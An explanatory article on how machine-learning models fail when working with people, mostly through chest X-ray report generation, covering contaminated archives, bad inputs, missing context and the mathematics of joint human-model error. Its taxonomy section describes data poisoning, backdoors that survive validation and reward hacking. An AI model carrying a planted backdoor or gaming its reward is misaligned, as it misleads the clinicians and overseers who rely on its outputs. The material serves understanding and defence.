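# How machine learning fails in joint work with people: contaminated training data, bad inputs and missing knowledge

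## Three ways a learned model goes wrong at work, and how joint performance is measured

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of written rules. Engineers collect the examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts a program until its outputs resemble those in the examples. The resulting program is called a model. People now work with models in hospitals, cars, warehouses and courts, and the work sometimes goes wrong even though nobody there meant any harm.

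Many of these failures have one of three causes. The training examples may be false or planted. The inputs the model receives in daily use may be blurred, false or unlike anything in those examples. Or the people who set up the task may have left out something important, so that the model learned something false from accurate records. All three occur in radiology. A radiologist examines a chest X-ray and writes a report, usually with findings (what the image shows) and an impression (a short conclusion for the doctor who ordered it). Several companies and hospitals have built models that write the first draft.

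### From old reports to a working model

Someone first has to decide what goes into the model and what should come out. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a drafting model that ran in a 12-hospital academic health system from November 2023. The model received the current images, the images from one earlier examination, and a few lines of text giving the procedure, the reason for it, the radiologist's name, the name of the earlier procedure and the time since then. It produced a report from these inputs.

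Training then runs through past X-rays and the reports that radiologists wrote for them. At each point in a report the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the procedure shifts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token the radiologist really wrote becomes more probable. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, give the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

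$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is everything the model receives, $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the radiologist's report, and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. No term in the formula depends on whether the report is true, or on whether anyone could have written it from $x$ alone, so the formula trains the model to imitate the reports in the archive in either case.

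Developers test a trained model on records that they kept out of training. The score on these held-out records is the usual evidence that a model works. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) point out in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* that this evidence holds only if the cases in use have the same distribution (the same mix of kinds, in the same proportions) as the cases in training, which is often untrue in real use. The test can also miss errors in the data. Held-out records usually come from the same archive as the training records, so an error found throughout the archive is also in the answers used to score the model.

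*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) calls everything up to this point development and everything after it fielding, which covers deployment, monitoring and upkeep. In the hospitals that Huang and colleagues studied, the model produced a draft in a median of three seconds. The radiologist could open it as a template and correct it, much as a senior doctor corrects a trainee's work.

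### Where each fault enters

Contaminated training data consists of false, planted or machine-made records that change what a model learns, whether or not anyone intended the change. Deliberate contamination is called data poisoning.

Training data can become contaminated by accident. For example, a patient may have a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung), but a model drafts "no acute findings" and a busy doctor signs the report. That report then joins the archive used to train the next model. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) simulated this cycle in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a report-writing model on 9,781 chest X-rays, then trained a fresh copy on the first model's reports, and so on for four generations, using the same real images each time. The rate of "no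 acute findings" reports despite confirmed disease rose from 13.3% to 40.3%, and the vocabulary shrank from 8,186 distinct words to 94.

This was a closed loop with no human-written reports after the start, a harsher condition than is likely in any hospital archive. The pneumothorax figures also conflict. In one passage detection falls from 82% to 30%, while in another the last model reports a pneumothorax in 95.2% of all images. The direction of the change is therefore more credible than its size.

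Bad inputs reach a model during use, and they come in several kinds. A noisy input, such as a blurred image or a mistyped message, was degraded before it reached the model. *CheXthought* (2026) tested whether four models recognised 300 blurred chest X-rays as substandard. Three models recognised all of them, while MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google, recognised 20%. When the X-rays had lowered resolution instead, the four models' recognition rates ranged from 12% to 90%. Developers can train models to handle poor images, but the gains so far are modest. On mildly degraded images, the method in *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images* (2026) raised a score for correct findings from 0.291 to 0.321 on a scale of 0 to 1.

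A wrong input reaches the model uncorrupted, but its content is false or incomplete. One test case in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) is a transfer letter that places an old pneumothorax on the left, while the department's own report places it on the right. Another is a practice letter that repeats a patient's claim that an outside scan was normal, with no report to support it. *MC-CXR* (2026) measures whether a model can resist such inputs. It pairs a current X-ray with something that points to a different finding, such as a misleading referral note or an earlier X-ray (sometimes another patient's), and counts the model's answer as correct only if it still matches the current image.

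Incomplete inputs also occur in live systems. Huang and colleagues ran a pneumothorax alarm silently alongside normal work. They meant it to skip patients whose pneumothorax was expected, but it flagged six cases that did not meet the criteria, because the patient's location and earlier readings had reached the electronic record late.

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the inputs a model was trained on, such as a single X-ray of a child given to a model trained only on adults. If the hospital then opens a children's ward, such X-rays become a regular part of the model's inputs, and this lasting change is called distribution shift. Chest X-ray models can lose accuracy when used at a different hospital, according to *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026), because scanners, patients and reporting habits all change together.

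The remaining fault, an incomplete-knowledge flaw, is an error built into a model because its data or its target omitted or misstated something that matters to the task. It enters earliest, when someone chooses what to record and what to predict. Radiologists constantly compare new X-rays with old ones, so their reports are full of phrases like "new from prior exam". Early developers gave their models only the current image and asked for the whole report. Ramesh (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, showed that, as a result, the models wrote comparisons with earlier examinations they had never received. The training reports were true when written, but developers had paired them with inputs that lacked the information needed to make those comparisons.

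Changing the training data can reduce this flaw. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023), 43.0% of generated reports referred to an unseen earlier report. Deleting such sentences from the training reports cut these references by 99.8%, but also lowered a score for clinical content by 4.0%. Kang and colleagues instead supplied the missing context during training. They compared this model with one trained without context, and withheld the context from both at test time. The model trained without context used words of comparison in 43.8% of its impressions, and the model trained with it did so in 25.8%. The researchers searched for 33 words and phrases, and some of these, such as "increased" and "developing", can describe a single image, so some of the uses they counted are probably harmless.

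By 2026 the problem was avoidable but still not rare. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models a single frontal X-ray from each of 478 emergency patients. Three radiologists then marked any content in the reports that could not have come from one image, such as a comparison or a patient's history. The rate of such content was 0.3% for the best model and 17.4% for the worst.

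These origins are hard for a radiologist to tell apart because they can all produce the same sentence in a draft report. A draft with "no acute findings" beside a visible pneumothorax could result from an archive full of reassuring machine-written reports, a blurred image, or a training set whose reports never mentioned small pneumothoraces.

### The 2019 taxonomy of failures

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), the best-known attempt to list such faults, divides them into intentional and unintentional failures. A failure is intentional when an active adversary tries to subvert the system, and unintentional when the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The researchers, from Microsoft and Harvard, wanted to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary.

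| Class | Failure | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Perturbation attack | Attacker alters a query to get a desired response |
| Intentional | Poisoning attack | Attacker contaminates the training phase |
| Intentional | Model inversion | Attacker recovers private features through careful queries |
| Intentional | Membership inference | Attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data |
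| Intentional | Model stealing | Attacker rebuilds the model from its answers |
| Intentional | Reprogramming | Attacker turns the model to a task its makers did not intend |
| Intentional | Physical adversarial example | Attacker makes a real object, such as patterned glasses, that fools the model |
| Intentional | Malicious provider recovering training data | Supplier extracts a customer's data through the customer's model |
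| Intentional | Supply chain attack | Attacker tampers with a model that others download |
| Intentional | Backdoor | Supplier builds in a fault that a secret trigger sets off |
| Intentional | Exploit of software dependencies | Attacker uses an ordinary software bug around the model |
| Unintended | Reward hacking | A system that learns from rewards collects them in a way its designers did not want |
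| Unintended | Side effects | Such a system disrupts its surroundings on the way to its goal |
| Unintended | Distributional shifts | The system fails to adapt when its environment changes |
| Unintended | Natural adversarial examples | The system fails on unaltered inputs that happen to be hard |
| Unintended | Common corruption | Tilt, zoom, noise or fog defeats the system |
| Unintended | Incomplete testing | Nobody tested the system under realistic conditions |

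Sorting failures by motive separates some that look identical in the workplace. Noise that an attacker adds to an X-ray belongs at the top of the table, while the same noise from a faulty detector belongs near the bottom. The table also has no row for the cycle that He and colleagues studied, because none of the six unintended failures covers training data that is false by accident. Reward hacking comes closest to an incomplete-knowledge flaw, since both involve a gap between the stated target and the real one, but Siva Kumar and colleagues limit it to systems that learn by trial and reward. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) announced a further taxonomy for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves.

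Siva Kumar and colleagues class poisoning as an intentional failure, which is right for an inquiry into who did what. But only the attacker intends the fault, and the team using the model can't see it. Poisoning needs no break-in or special privileges, because an attacker can submit bad data through the same channel as any ordinary user. In their medical example, researchers planted false records at a rate of 8% in data for predicting doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the dose changed by 75.06% for half of the patients. A doctor using that model would see a dose with no sign that false records had affected it.

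Testing may not reveal a backdoor in a model, because a backdoored model can perform well on most inputs, including those its buyer holds out for validation.

Intent still matters in one respect, because a poisoner can choose which cases go wrong and may choose the ones people are least likely to check. Accidental contamination is not targeted in this way. Defences that catch deliberate poisoning can miss accidental contamination, and vice versa.

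### Forms of joint work

How much damage these faults do depends on the person's role. Often the model advises and the person decides, as with the radiologist's draft. Nothing reaches the patient's doctor until a person has signed it, so a wrong sentence does no harm if the radiologist strikes it out.

In other arrangements, the model acts and the person supervises, as when a car steers itself and the driver watches the road. By the time the person notices an error, it is already under way, and they may have only a second or two to correct it. Some designs reduce this problem with deferral, a rule by which the model hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. A radiology department could let a model sign off X-rays that it scores as clearly normal and defer the rest. Safety would then depend on the X-rays that the model signed off but should have deferred.

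People and machines also do physical work together, handling the same object or moving in the same space, such as when a warehouse worker works beside a robot arm. The person has no draft to check, so if the model misjudges where their hand is, their only correction may be to pull the hand away.

### Counting agreement

Joint performance is the accuracy, or other outcome, that a person and a model reach together. For the radiologist, it is measured on the signed report, not the draft. Complementarity is a stricter standard that requires the pair to do better than either the person or the model alone. Huang and colleagues had radiologists grade finished reports without knowing which had begun as model drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy between those reports and the ones radiologists wrote alone. The reviewers did not grade the unedited drafts, so the study doesn't show whether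 the pair did better than the model alone.

The omission matters more as models improve. In the comparison by Lim and colleagues, reviewers found unacceptable, clinically significant misses in 5.3% of their ratings of AIRead, the best model, and in 13.9% of their ratings of the radiologists' routine reports. A strike had overloaded some of those radiologists, and at least one author is affiliated with AIRead's maker. But if the figures hold elsewhere, a radiologist who edits AIRead's drafts must get the rate below 5.3%, not just below 13.9%, to show complementarity.

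To find out why a person and a model do well or badly together, researchers count how often the person agrees with the model. The usual table comes from *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021), which used it in experiments on familiar and unfamiliar cases. The paper's terms are "overtrust" and "undertrust". Over-reliance and under-reliance are plainer names, since the table records what people did and not how they felt. The counts below are invented and show answers to whether there is a pneumothorax in each of 100 X-rays.

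| | Model right (90) | Model wrong (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | Appropriate agreement: 85 | Over-reliance: 7 |
| Person rejects | Under-reliance: 5 | Appropriate disagreement: 3 |

The pair is right in 85 + 3 = 88 cases. If the radiologist alone would have been right in 84, the model has helped. But the pair does worse than the model alone, which is right in 90, because the radiologist overturned more right answers than wrong ones. Over-reliance here is 7% of all cases but 70% of the model's errors. The second figure better measures how well the person works as a check, and a reader of any experiment should check which one is reported.

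Over-reliance is a count of the wrong outputs a person accepts, whatever the reason. The person may have checked carefully and still been fooled, or may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Good drafts can encourage this bias. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found no errors in 97.4% of the model's sentences and 97.7% of their colleagues' sentences. Someone who accepts every sentence from the model will nearly always be right, but will also pass the errors in 12.3% of its reports.

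One aid is to show the model's confidence beside each output. This helps only to the extent that the confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. If it is well calibrated, about nine in ten findings marked "90% certain" will be correct.

Free text makes the counting harder. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, but a radiologist can replace a false sentence with another false one. Also, not every edit is a rejection. Huang and colleagues found that radiologists made a median of 31 word changes per 100 words of the chest drafts before signing them. Some of those changes corrected errors and others only suited the radiologist's style, but the measure counts both the same way.

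## Theory: when a person and a model together make fewer errors than either alone

Counts of accepted and rejected advice describe a finished experiment, but converting them to rates also helps predict how well a person and a model will do together once the model gets worse. Contaminated training data, bad inputs and missing knowledge can each make it worse.

### The joint error rate

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax. A person sees the model's answer and accepts or rejects it. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $w$ the share of its wrong answers that the person accepts, and $o$ the share of its right answers that the person rejects.

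The model is wrong in a share $1-a$ of cases, and accepting a share $w$ of those answers adds $(1-a)w$ to the error rate. It is right in a share $a$ of cases, and rejecting a share $o$ of those adds $a\,o$, because the only other answer is wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer adds no error, so the joint error rate is

$$E=(1-a)\,w+a\,o$$

If the person alone errs at a rate $p$, the pair beats the person when $E<p$ and beats the model when $E<1-a$. Solving both for $a$, with $w$ larger than $o$, gives the range in which the pair beats both:

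$$\frac{w-p}{w-o}<a<\frac{1-w}{1-w+o}$$

Below this range the model is too weak to help. Above it, the person overturns more right answers than wrong ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $w=0.6$, $o=0.05$ and the person alone errs on 20% of cases. The pair then beats the person only if $a$ is above about 0.73, and beats the model only if $a$ is below about 0.89. Now suppose a fault, such as a new scanner that produces unfamiliar images, cuts the model's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.70.

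| Situation | $a$ | $w$ | $o$ | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 89.5% |
| After it, person unaware | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 78.5% |
| After it, person more careful | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 87.5% |

In the second row, the pair does worse than the person would alone (80%). In the third, it does much better than either the person or the model alone, even though the model is no better than in the second. But the third row assumes that the person becomes more suspicious in the cases where the model is wrong. Someone who distrusts the model more in every case will also reject more of its good advice, and once $o$ passes about 0.16, the pair no longer does better than the person alone.

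These invented rates are close to some real ones. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven clinical studies in which experts answered, saw a model's advice and then gave a final answer. In one, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of bowel lesions. From the published counts, $w$ was about 0.58 and $o$ about 0.055. The endoscopists alone were right 77% of the time, so the formula puts the useful range of model accuracy between 66% and 88%. The model's accuracy was 73%, inside that range, and with its advice the endoscopists were right 80% of the time.

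The person and model together made fewer errors than either alone in only three of the seven studies. The counts reported by Campagner and colleagues suggest that the other four pairings did badly because experts rejected correct advice. When an expert's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, the expert kept the wrong answer 59% to 84% of the time. Campagner and colleagues instead blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it. But in those four studies, experts whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time, so they had largely kept their independence. Most of the seven studies used simulated models, so they are better evidence about how people treat advice than about any particular product.

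Neither $w$ nor $o$ is a fixed trait of a person. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points in an art task and 7 in a dermatology task. Researchers also define the rates differently. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts over-reliance only where the person first disagreed with the model. This leaves out clips that both got wrong from the start, so the endoscopists' over-reliance becomes 36% instead of 58%. Their under-reliance becomes 23% instead of 5.5%. Using the 36% and 23% in the formula would give the wrong joint error rate.

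Campagner and colleagues also prove exact conditions for complementarity, which they call synergy. The pair beats the model if the final decisions correct more of the model's errors than they introduce, and it beats the person if the same is true relative to the person's first answers. Because these conditions only count errors, they require no assumption about where the data came from, and they hold under contaminated data, bad inputs and incomplete knowledge. However, nobody can check them without knowing the right answers.

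### When harm requires two misses

Some work is arranged so that the person and the model each look for hazards, and anyone responsible acts if either raises an alarm. A hazard then gets through only if both miss it. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, used this arrangement to criticise a test that had judged models unsafe for laboratories because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. If a person detects 80% and a model 70%, and their misses are independent, the share that gets through is

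$$0.2\times0.3=0.06$$

So a model that is worse than the person still cuts undetected hazards from 20% to 6%. But if the model misses every hazard that the person misses, 20% go undetected, the same as without the model.

When the person chooses whether to accept the model's advice, a weak model can make the pair perform worse than the person alone. Under the either-alarm rule, however, a weak model can't cause a miss unless it changes how carefully the person looks. With this model, if misses are independent, the person's own detection rate would have to fall from 80% to below 33% before the pair missed more than the person used to. That margin is wide, but it shrinks as the model gets worse or the misses begin to overlap.

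Acting on an alarm from either the person or the model also increases false alarms. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 checks involve a real hazard, and the person and the model each raise a false alarm on 10% of the safe checks, independently. Acting on either alarm catches 9.4 of the 10 hazards on average but produces 188 false alarms. Requiring both to agree would cut the false alarms to about 10 but catch only 5.6 hazards. Campagner and colleagues similarly find that acting on either alarm works better for common conditions, and requiring agreement works better for rare ones. Radpour treats a false alarm as a minor inconvenience, which is reasonable for an explosion risk but less so for a hospital ward where staff have learned to ignore the alarm.

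### Why misses overlap

Between independence and full overlap, the correlation of the errors settles the matter. If the two miss at rates $e_H$ and $e_M$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, both miss at the rate

$$e_He_M+\rho\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_M(1-e_M)}$$

Real correlations are well above zero. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.41 between a model's errors and those of human panels on a set of AI-safety questions. At that correlation, 13.5% of hazards in the hazard example would get through instead of 6%. In the endoscopy study, the model and the doctor's first answer were both wrong on 13.0% of clips, compared with 6.3% if their errors had been independent. Pairing a model with a second model may work less well than pairing it with a person, because the errors of two language models, Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation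 of 0.60 on the same safety questions.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, explain the overlap by imagining a common pool of cues about a case, some of which reach the person and some the model. Their overlap coefficient $\lambda$ is the share of the model's cues that the person already has. If a small pneumothorax doesn't show up on an X-ray, neither a radiologist nor a model reading that X-ray gets a cue from it that would reveal the problem. A radiologist who has also examined the patient may have one. Improving the model doesn't necessarily help, because a model that extracts more cues from the same pool picks up those the person has and those the person lacks in roughly the same proportions as before.

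Each of the three faults can lead the person and the model to make some of the same errors. A model trained on signed reports learns to repeat the omissions of the people who signed them, and those same people may later check its output. A referral letter that names the wrong lung can mislead both the person and the model. Missing knowledge leads to shared errors when both rely on the same false assumption, for example that a patient doesn't have a condition because the record doesn't mention it. If only the model relies on that assumption, the resulting errors are ones the person doesn't share and has a real chance of catching.

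Overlap also makes agreement between a person and a model look like stronger evidence than it is. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects 1 patient in 1,000, with a doctor and a model who each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from either one puts the chance of disease at 6.5%, and independent flags from both raise it to 83.1%. But if the two always flag the same patients, the chance stays at 6.5% after the second flag. If a doctor treats patients because the second flag seems to confirm the first, most of the patients treated will be healthy.

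They call this mistake correlation neglect, and they work out its cost when people estimate a quantity. Information here means precision, the inverse of the variance of a signal around the truth. For a person who treats the model's estimate as independent, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{\tau_0+\tau_H+(1+2\lambda)\,\tau_A}{(\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A)^2}$$

where $\tau_0$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ are the precisions of prior knowledge, the person's signal and the model's signal. The $2\lambda$ in the numerator is the penalty for overlap. If it is large enough, truthful advice makes the person worse. Setting $\tau_0=\tau_H=1$ shows how much depends on $\lambda$. At 30% overlap, the pair beats both members for any model up to about 2.2 times as precise as the person. At 70%, the pair does so only if the model is between 0.8 and 1.06 times as precise. Below that range the person should ignore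 the model, and above it the model should work alone.

Those numbers are based on the assumptions that errors are normally distributed and that the person knows exactly how accurate the model is. Contaminated data or an unfamiliar input would break the second assumption first, because the person would keep giving the model's output the weight justified by its accuracy before the fault.

### The deferral rule

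Another way to combine a person and a model is to give each case to whichever is less likely to get it wrong. If $e_H(x)$ and $e_M(x)$ are their chances of error on case $x$, the model should hand the case over when

$$e_H(x)<e_M(x)$$

In practice, developers estimate $e_M(x)$ as one minus the model's confidence score. Suppose a model misreads 5% of 700 clear X-rays and 40% of 300 difficult ones, while a radiologist misreads 20% of each kind. If the model's confidence is calibrated, it keeps the clear X-rays and passes the difficult ones to the radiologist. The model then makes 35 errors and the radiologist makes 60, for a total of 95. The model alone would make 155 errors, and the radiologist alone would make 200.

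Now suppose the model states 90% confidence on the difficult X-rays but is still right on only 60%. It hands none of them to the radiologist, and the total goes back to 155 errors. The radiologist is as skilled as before but never sees the cases where that skill would help. Too little confidence is also harmful. If the model states 75% confidence on the clear X-rays, it hands over everything, and the department ends up with 200 errors and saves no work.

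Using the radiologist's average error rate in the comparison can also lead to the wrong choice. A radiologist who errs on 20% of X-rays overall might err on 9% of the clear ones and 45% of the difficult ones. The model should then handle the difficult ones, because it errs on only 40% of them. A rule based on the radiologist's average would give them to the radiologist, adding 15 errors for every 300 difficult X-rays.

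All three faults can make a model's confidence estimate unreliable. Poisoned records can make a model confidently wrong on the cases an attacker chose. A model's confidence is not guaranteed to drop when an input is unlike anything in training. A model with an incomplete-knowledge flaw may be perfectly calibrated for the target its developers chose, such as "the report mentions a pneumothorax", but badly calibrated for whether the patient has one. Recalibrating on more records of the same kind won't reveal this miscalibration.

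A person who accepts or rejects advice is making the same choice that a rule would make. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal chooser who sees the case and both answers, and takes the answer with the better expected payoff. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, from following the model too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong cases. The distinction matters because the acceptance rate alone is a poor guide to joint accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which a model is right 66.7% of the time, a person follows it 66.7% of the time, and their joint accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%. Training that only improves the acceptance rate might leave most of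 people's errors in place.

### Bounds on complementarity

If the person and the model give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is right. The maximum accuracy from choosing between their answers is therefore one minus the rate at which both are wrong. If each is 80% accurate, that maximum is 96% when their errors are independent, 89.6% when the errors have a correlation of 0.4, and 83.2% when the correlation is 0.8.

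To reach the ceiling, a team must know which member to believe when the two disagree. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ask how close a rule can get if it uses only the two answers and the two confidence levels. They prove that, under their assumptions, such a rule can achieve complementarity only when the error correlation is below a threshold. This is because members with highly correlated errors tend to disagree on cases where both are unsure, so confidence is a poor guide to which one is right.

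The theorem's exact correlation threshold is hard to use. When both members are equally accurate and not much better than a coin flip, the threshold roughly equals their accuracy. The paper applies this approximation to members who are 80% accurate, giving a threshold of 0.8, but then states that near-perfect members need a correlation near zero, when the approximation would give a threshold near 1. The fuller formula gives 3.2 at 80% accuracy, which no correlation can reach because the maximum is 1. The general pattern, that pairs gain more when their correlation is below the threshold, has better support. In 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers, those below the predicted threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average over their better member, while those above it gained 0.3, which chance could explain.

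Guo, Wu and Yiu also allow for confidence estimates that are only slightly poor. They measure the gap between a model's average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones, and their correction lowers the threshold as the gap falls below 1. A model that averages 90% confidence when right and 60% when wrong has a gap of 0.3, which is too small for the correction to give a meaningful threshold. They say that severely overconfident language models fall outside the result. Many of the faults that matter here also fall outside it, since a poisoned or misinformed model can be as confident in its errors as in its right answers.

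Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, start from a more realistic position: the person doesn't know how good the model is. Someone who knew exactly how the model's estimates relate to the truth could gain from any new information in them. Without that knowledge, the person needs a rule that helps across every possibility they consider plausible. Such a rule exists if the model's estimates have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth and its errors aren't positively correlated with the person's. If they are, a guaranteed gain requires

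$$\gamma<\delta v$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, $\delta$ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's estimates and the truth, and $v$ is the share of the variance in the person's estimates that is noise. An expert has a small $v$, so even a little overlap removes the guarantee.

Byun and Wilder then measured how strongly human and model errors were correlated. The correlation was 0.963 between human forecasters and GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, on 181 forecasting questions. It was 0.216 between people and the smaller GPT-5-mini on predictions of the results of 43 social-science experiments. Instructions meant to make the models err differently turned the correlation negative in only one of 12 attempts.

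The figure of 0.963 probably overstates the shared blind spots. When an event is close to a coin flip, any two sensible forecasters will miss in the same direction, whatever information they used. The human forecasts also had a mean squared error of 0.514, while answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25, so there may be a problem with how the data were coded. The social-science figure looks more reliable, but it is also positive, which is the unhelpful direction.

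The guarantee assumes that everything except the model's relation to the truth is known, including the person's accuracy. It also requires that relation to stay positive. Poisoned data could reverse it for a chosen group of cases, and the guarantee would then fail for that group even if the model remained useful on average.

### Instability across topics

A team could try to avoid these worst-case conditions by measuring how the person and the model err on past cases and weighting their future answers accordingly. Byun and Wilder tested this by fitting the weights on all topics but one and applying them to the topic left out. They compared these weights with weights fitted on that topic itself.

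The borrowed weights raised the squared error by 54% for experiments about the credibility of sexual-misconduct claims, and made it nearly seven times as large for those about race and ethnicity, though from a low base. They did slightly better on gender norms and roughly halved the error on a group of questions about prices, perhaps because the other topics supplied more data. Changes in the measured relationship between human and model estimates didn't reliably predict on which topics the borrowed weights would do worse, so a team that moved its weights to a new topic would have had little warning. The figures for individual topics are uncertain, because only 43 experiments were divided among ten topics.

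The benefit of advice may vary less than the best way to weight it. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) estimated how often people went from a wrong answer on their own to a right one with a model's help. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the figure was 32% in physics, 29% in mathematics and 26% in moral reasoning. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, it was about four percentage points lower in each subject. Those people could judge each answer individually, whereas Byun and Wilder's weights were fixed in advance.

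### Joint prediction sets

One method keeps adjusting as conditions change. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, replace the single answer with a prediction set, a short list meant to contain the right answer. The person proposes a list, and the model removes unlikely entries and adds likely ones that the person left out. The aim is the shortest list that meets two targets:

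- When the person's list contains the right answer, the final list drops it in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases.
- When the person's list lacks the right answer, the final list recovers it in at least a share $1-\delta$ of cases.

The best solution provably uses two cut-offs on a single score, which is higher for answers the model considers less probable. An answer the person proposed stays if its score is below one cut-off, and an answer the person omitted is added if its score is below the other. The simpler version of the method sets both cut-offs from past cases and keeps them fixed. Its guarantee requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and any lasting shift in the data violates this requirement.

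The online version adjusts its two cut-offs after every case. If the person's list contained the right answer and the final list dropped it, the cut-off for proposed answers loosens a little. If the final list kept it, that cut-off tightens by a smaller amount. The other cut-off changes in the same way after cases where the person's list lacked the right answer. Over time the error rates approach their targets for any sequence of cases, even if the inputs degrade or people propose different lists as they get used to the model.

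In a test on heavily distorted images, people's two-item lists contained the right answer 80% of the time. The joint lists, which aimed to keep 95% of people's right answers and recover 70% of their omissions, contained it 90% of the time and averaged 1.49 items. The model alone needed 1.65 items for about the same coverage. When Noorani and colleagues changed the level of distortion or the length of the human lists partway through, the online version stayed near its targets, but fixed cut-offs did not. They also tested the online version on medical records ordered from younger to older patients. The joint lists again beat both the human lists and the model's, but the records were synthetic and a rule-based program supplied the "human" lists.

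The guarantee covers long-run averages, and it can take thousands of cases to become tight. With a typical small update step (0.05) and a 5% target, the proven margin is 21 percentage points after 100 cases in which the person's list was right, and about 2 points after 1,000. Cases in which the list was wrong accumulate more slowly. If one list in ten is wrong, it takes 10,000 cases to collect 1,000 of them. An attacker could also spoil one rare kind of case while barely changing the average.

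Adapting also requires someone to supply the right answer after every case. That may be possible when the fault is a blurred image or a new group of patients, and the method suits those faults well. However, it does not protect against false answers. In radiology, the closest thing to a right answer is often a signed report. If a pneumothorax was missed and the report repeats the error, the method records a success and tightens its cut-off.

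## Experiments on models trained on contaminated data

Researchers measure the effect of false records in an archive by adding a known amount of contamination to training data and comparing the resulting model with one trained on clean data.

### How a few bad records change a model

A classifier in effect learns what share of similar training cases carry each label. Take all X-rays that show the same faint line near the edge of the lung, and let $q$ be the share of those patients who have a pneumothorax. A model that gives the more common label will answer "pneumothorax" when $q$ is above 0.5, and this dividing line is its decision boundary. If labellers make random mistakes at a rate $r$ in both directions, the share labelled as pneumothorax becomes

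$$q'=(1-r)\,q+r\,(1-q)$$

As long as $r$ is below one half, $q'$ is above 0.5 exactly when $q$ is, so with enough data the model keeps the same decision boundary and only becomes less confident. One-sided mistakes move the boundary. If labellers miss a share $m$ of the real cases and make no other errors, then $q'=(1-m)\,q$, and the boundary shifts to $q=1/(2(1-m))$. If they miss a fifth of pneumothoraces, for example, it shifts from 50% to 62.5%, and the model classifies X-rays with probabilities between those values as negative, even though most of those patients have a pneumothorax.

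Random mistakes in training data do more harm when there are few examples, because they are less likely to average out. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) gives the example of a harmless mole labelled as melanoma. The photograph shows no sign of melanoma, so the model may instead learn to link the label to the lighting or sensor noise in the image.

The damage also depends on the task. *LiLAW* (2025) reports the accuracy of medical image classifiers after random corruption of their training labels:

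| Task | Clean labels | 10% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 95.5% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
| Blood cells | 98.5% | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 89.0% | 85.4% | 84.2% |
| Skin lesions | 79.9% | 76.1% | 68.0% |
| Retinal scans | 75.7% | 72.8% | 60.8% |
| Breast ultrasound | 85.8% | 83.9% | 70.1% |

The last column probably overstates the number of wrong labels. The pneumonia task has only two answers, so flipping half of the labels would leave nothing to learn, but the model still scored 84.2%. The procedure may have replaced labels at random, in which case some of the new labels were correct.

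For a language model, the number of false documents on a topic matters less than their share of all documents on it. Suppose the training data contains 50 false documents about a disease. They are 0.1% of what the model reads about it if there are also 50,000 true ones, but half if there are only 50 true ones. There are no true documents about an invented disease, such as bixonimania, so the false ones are all the model reads about it.

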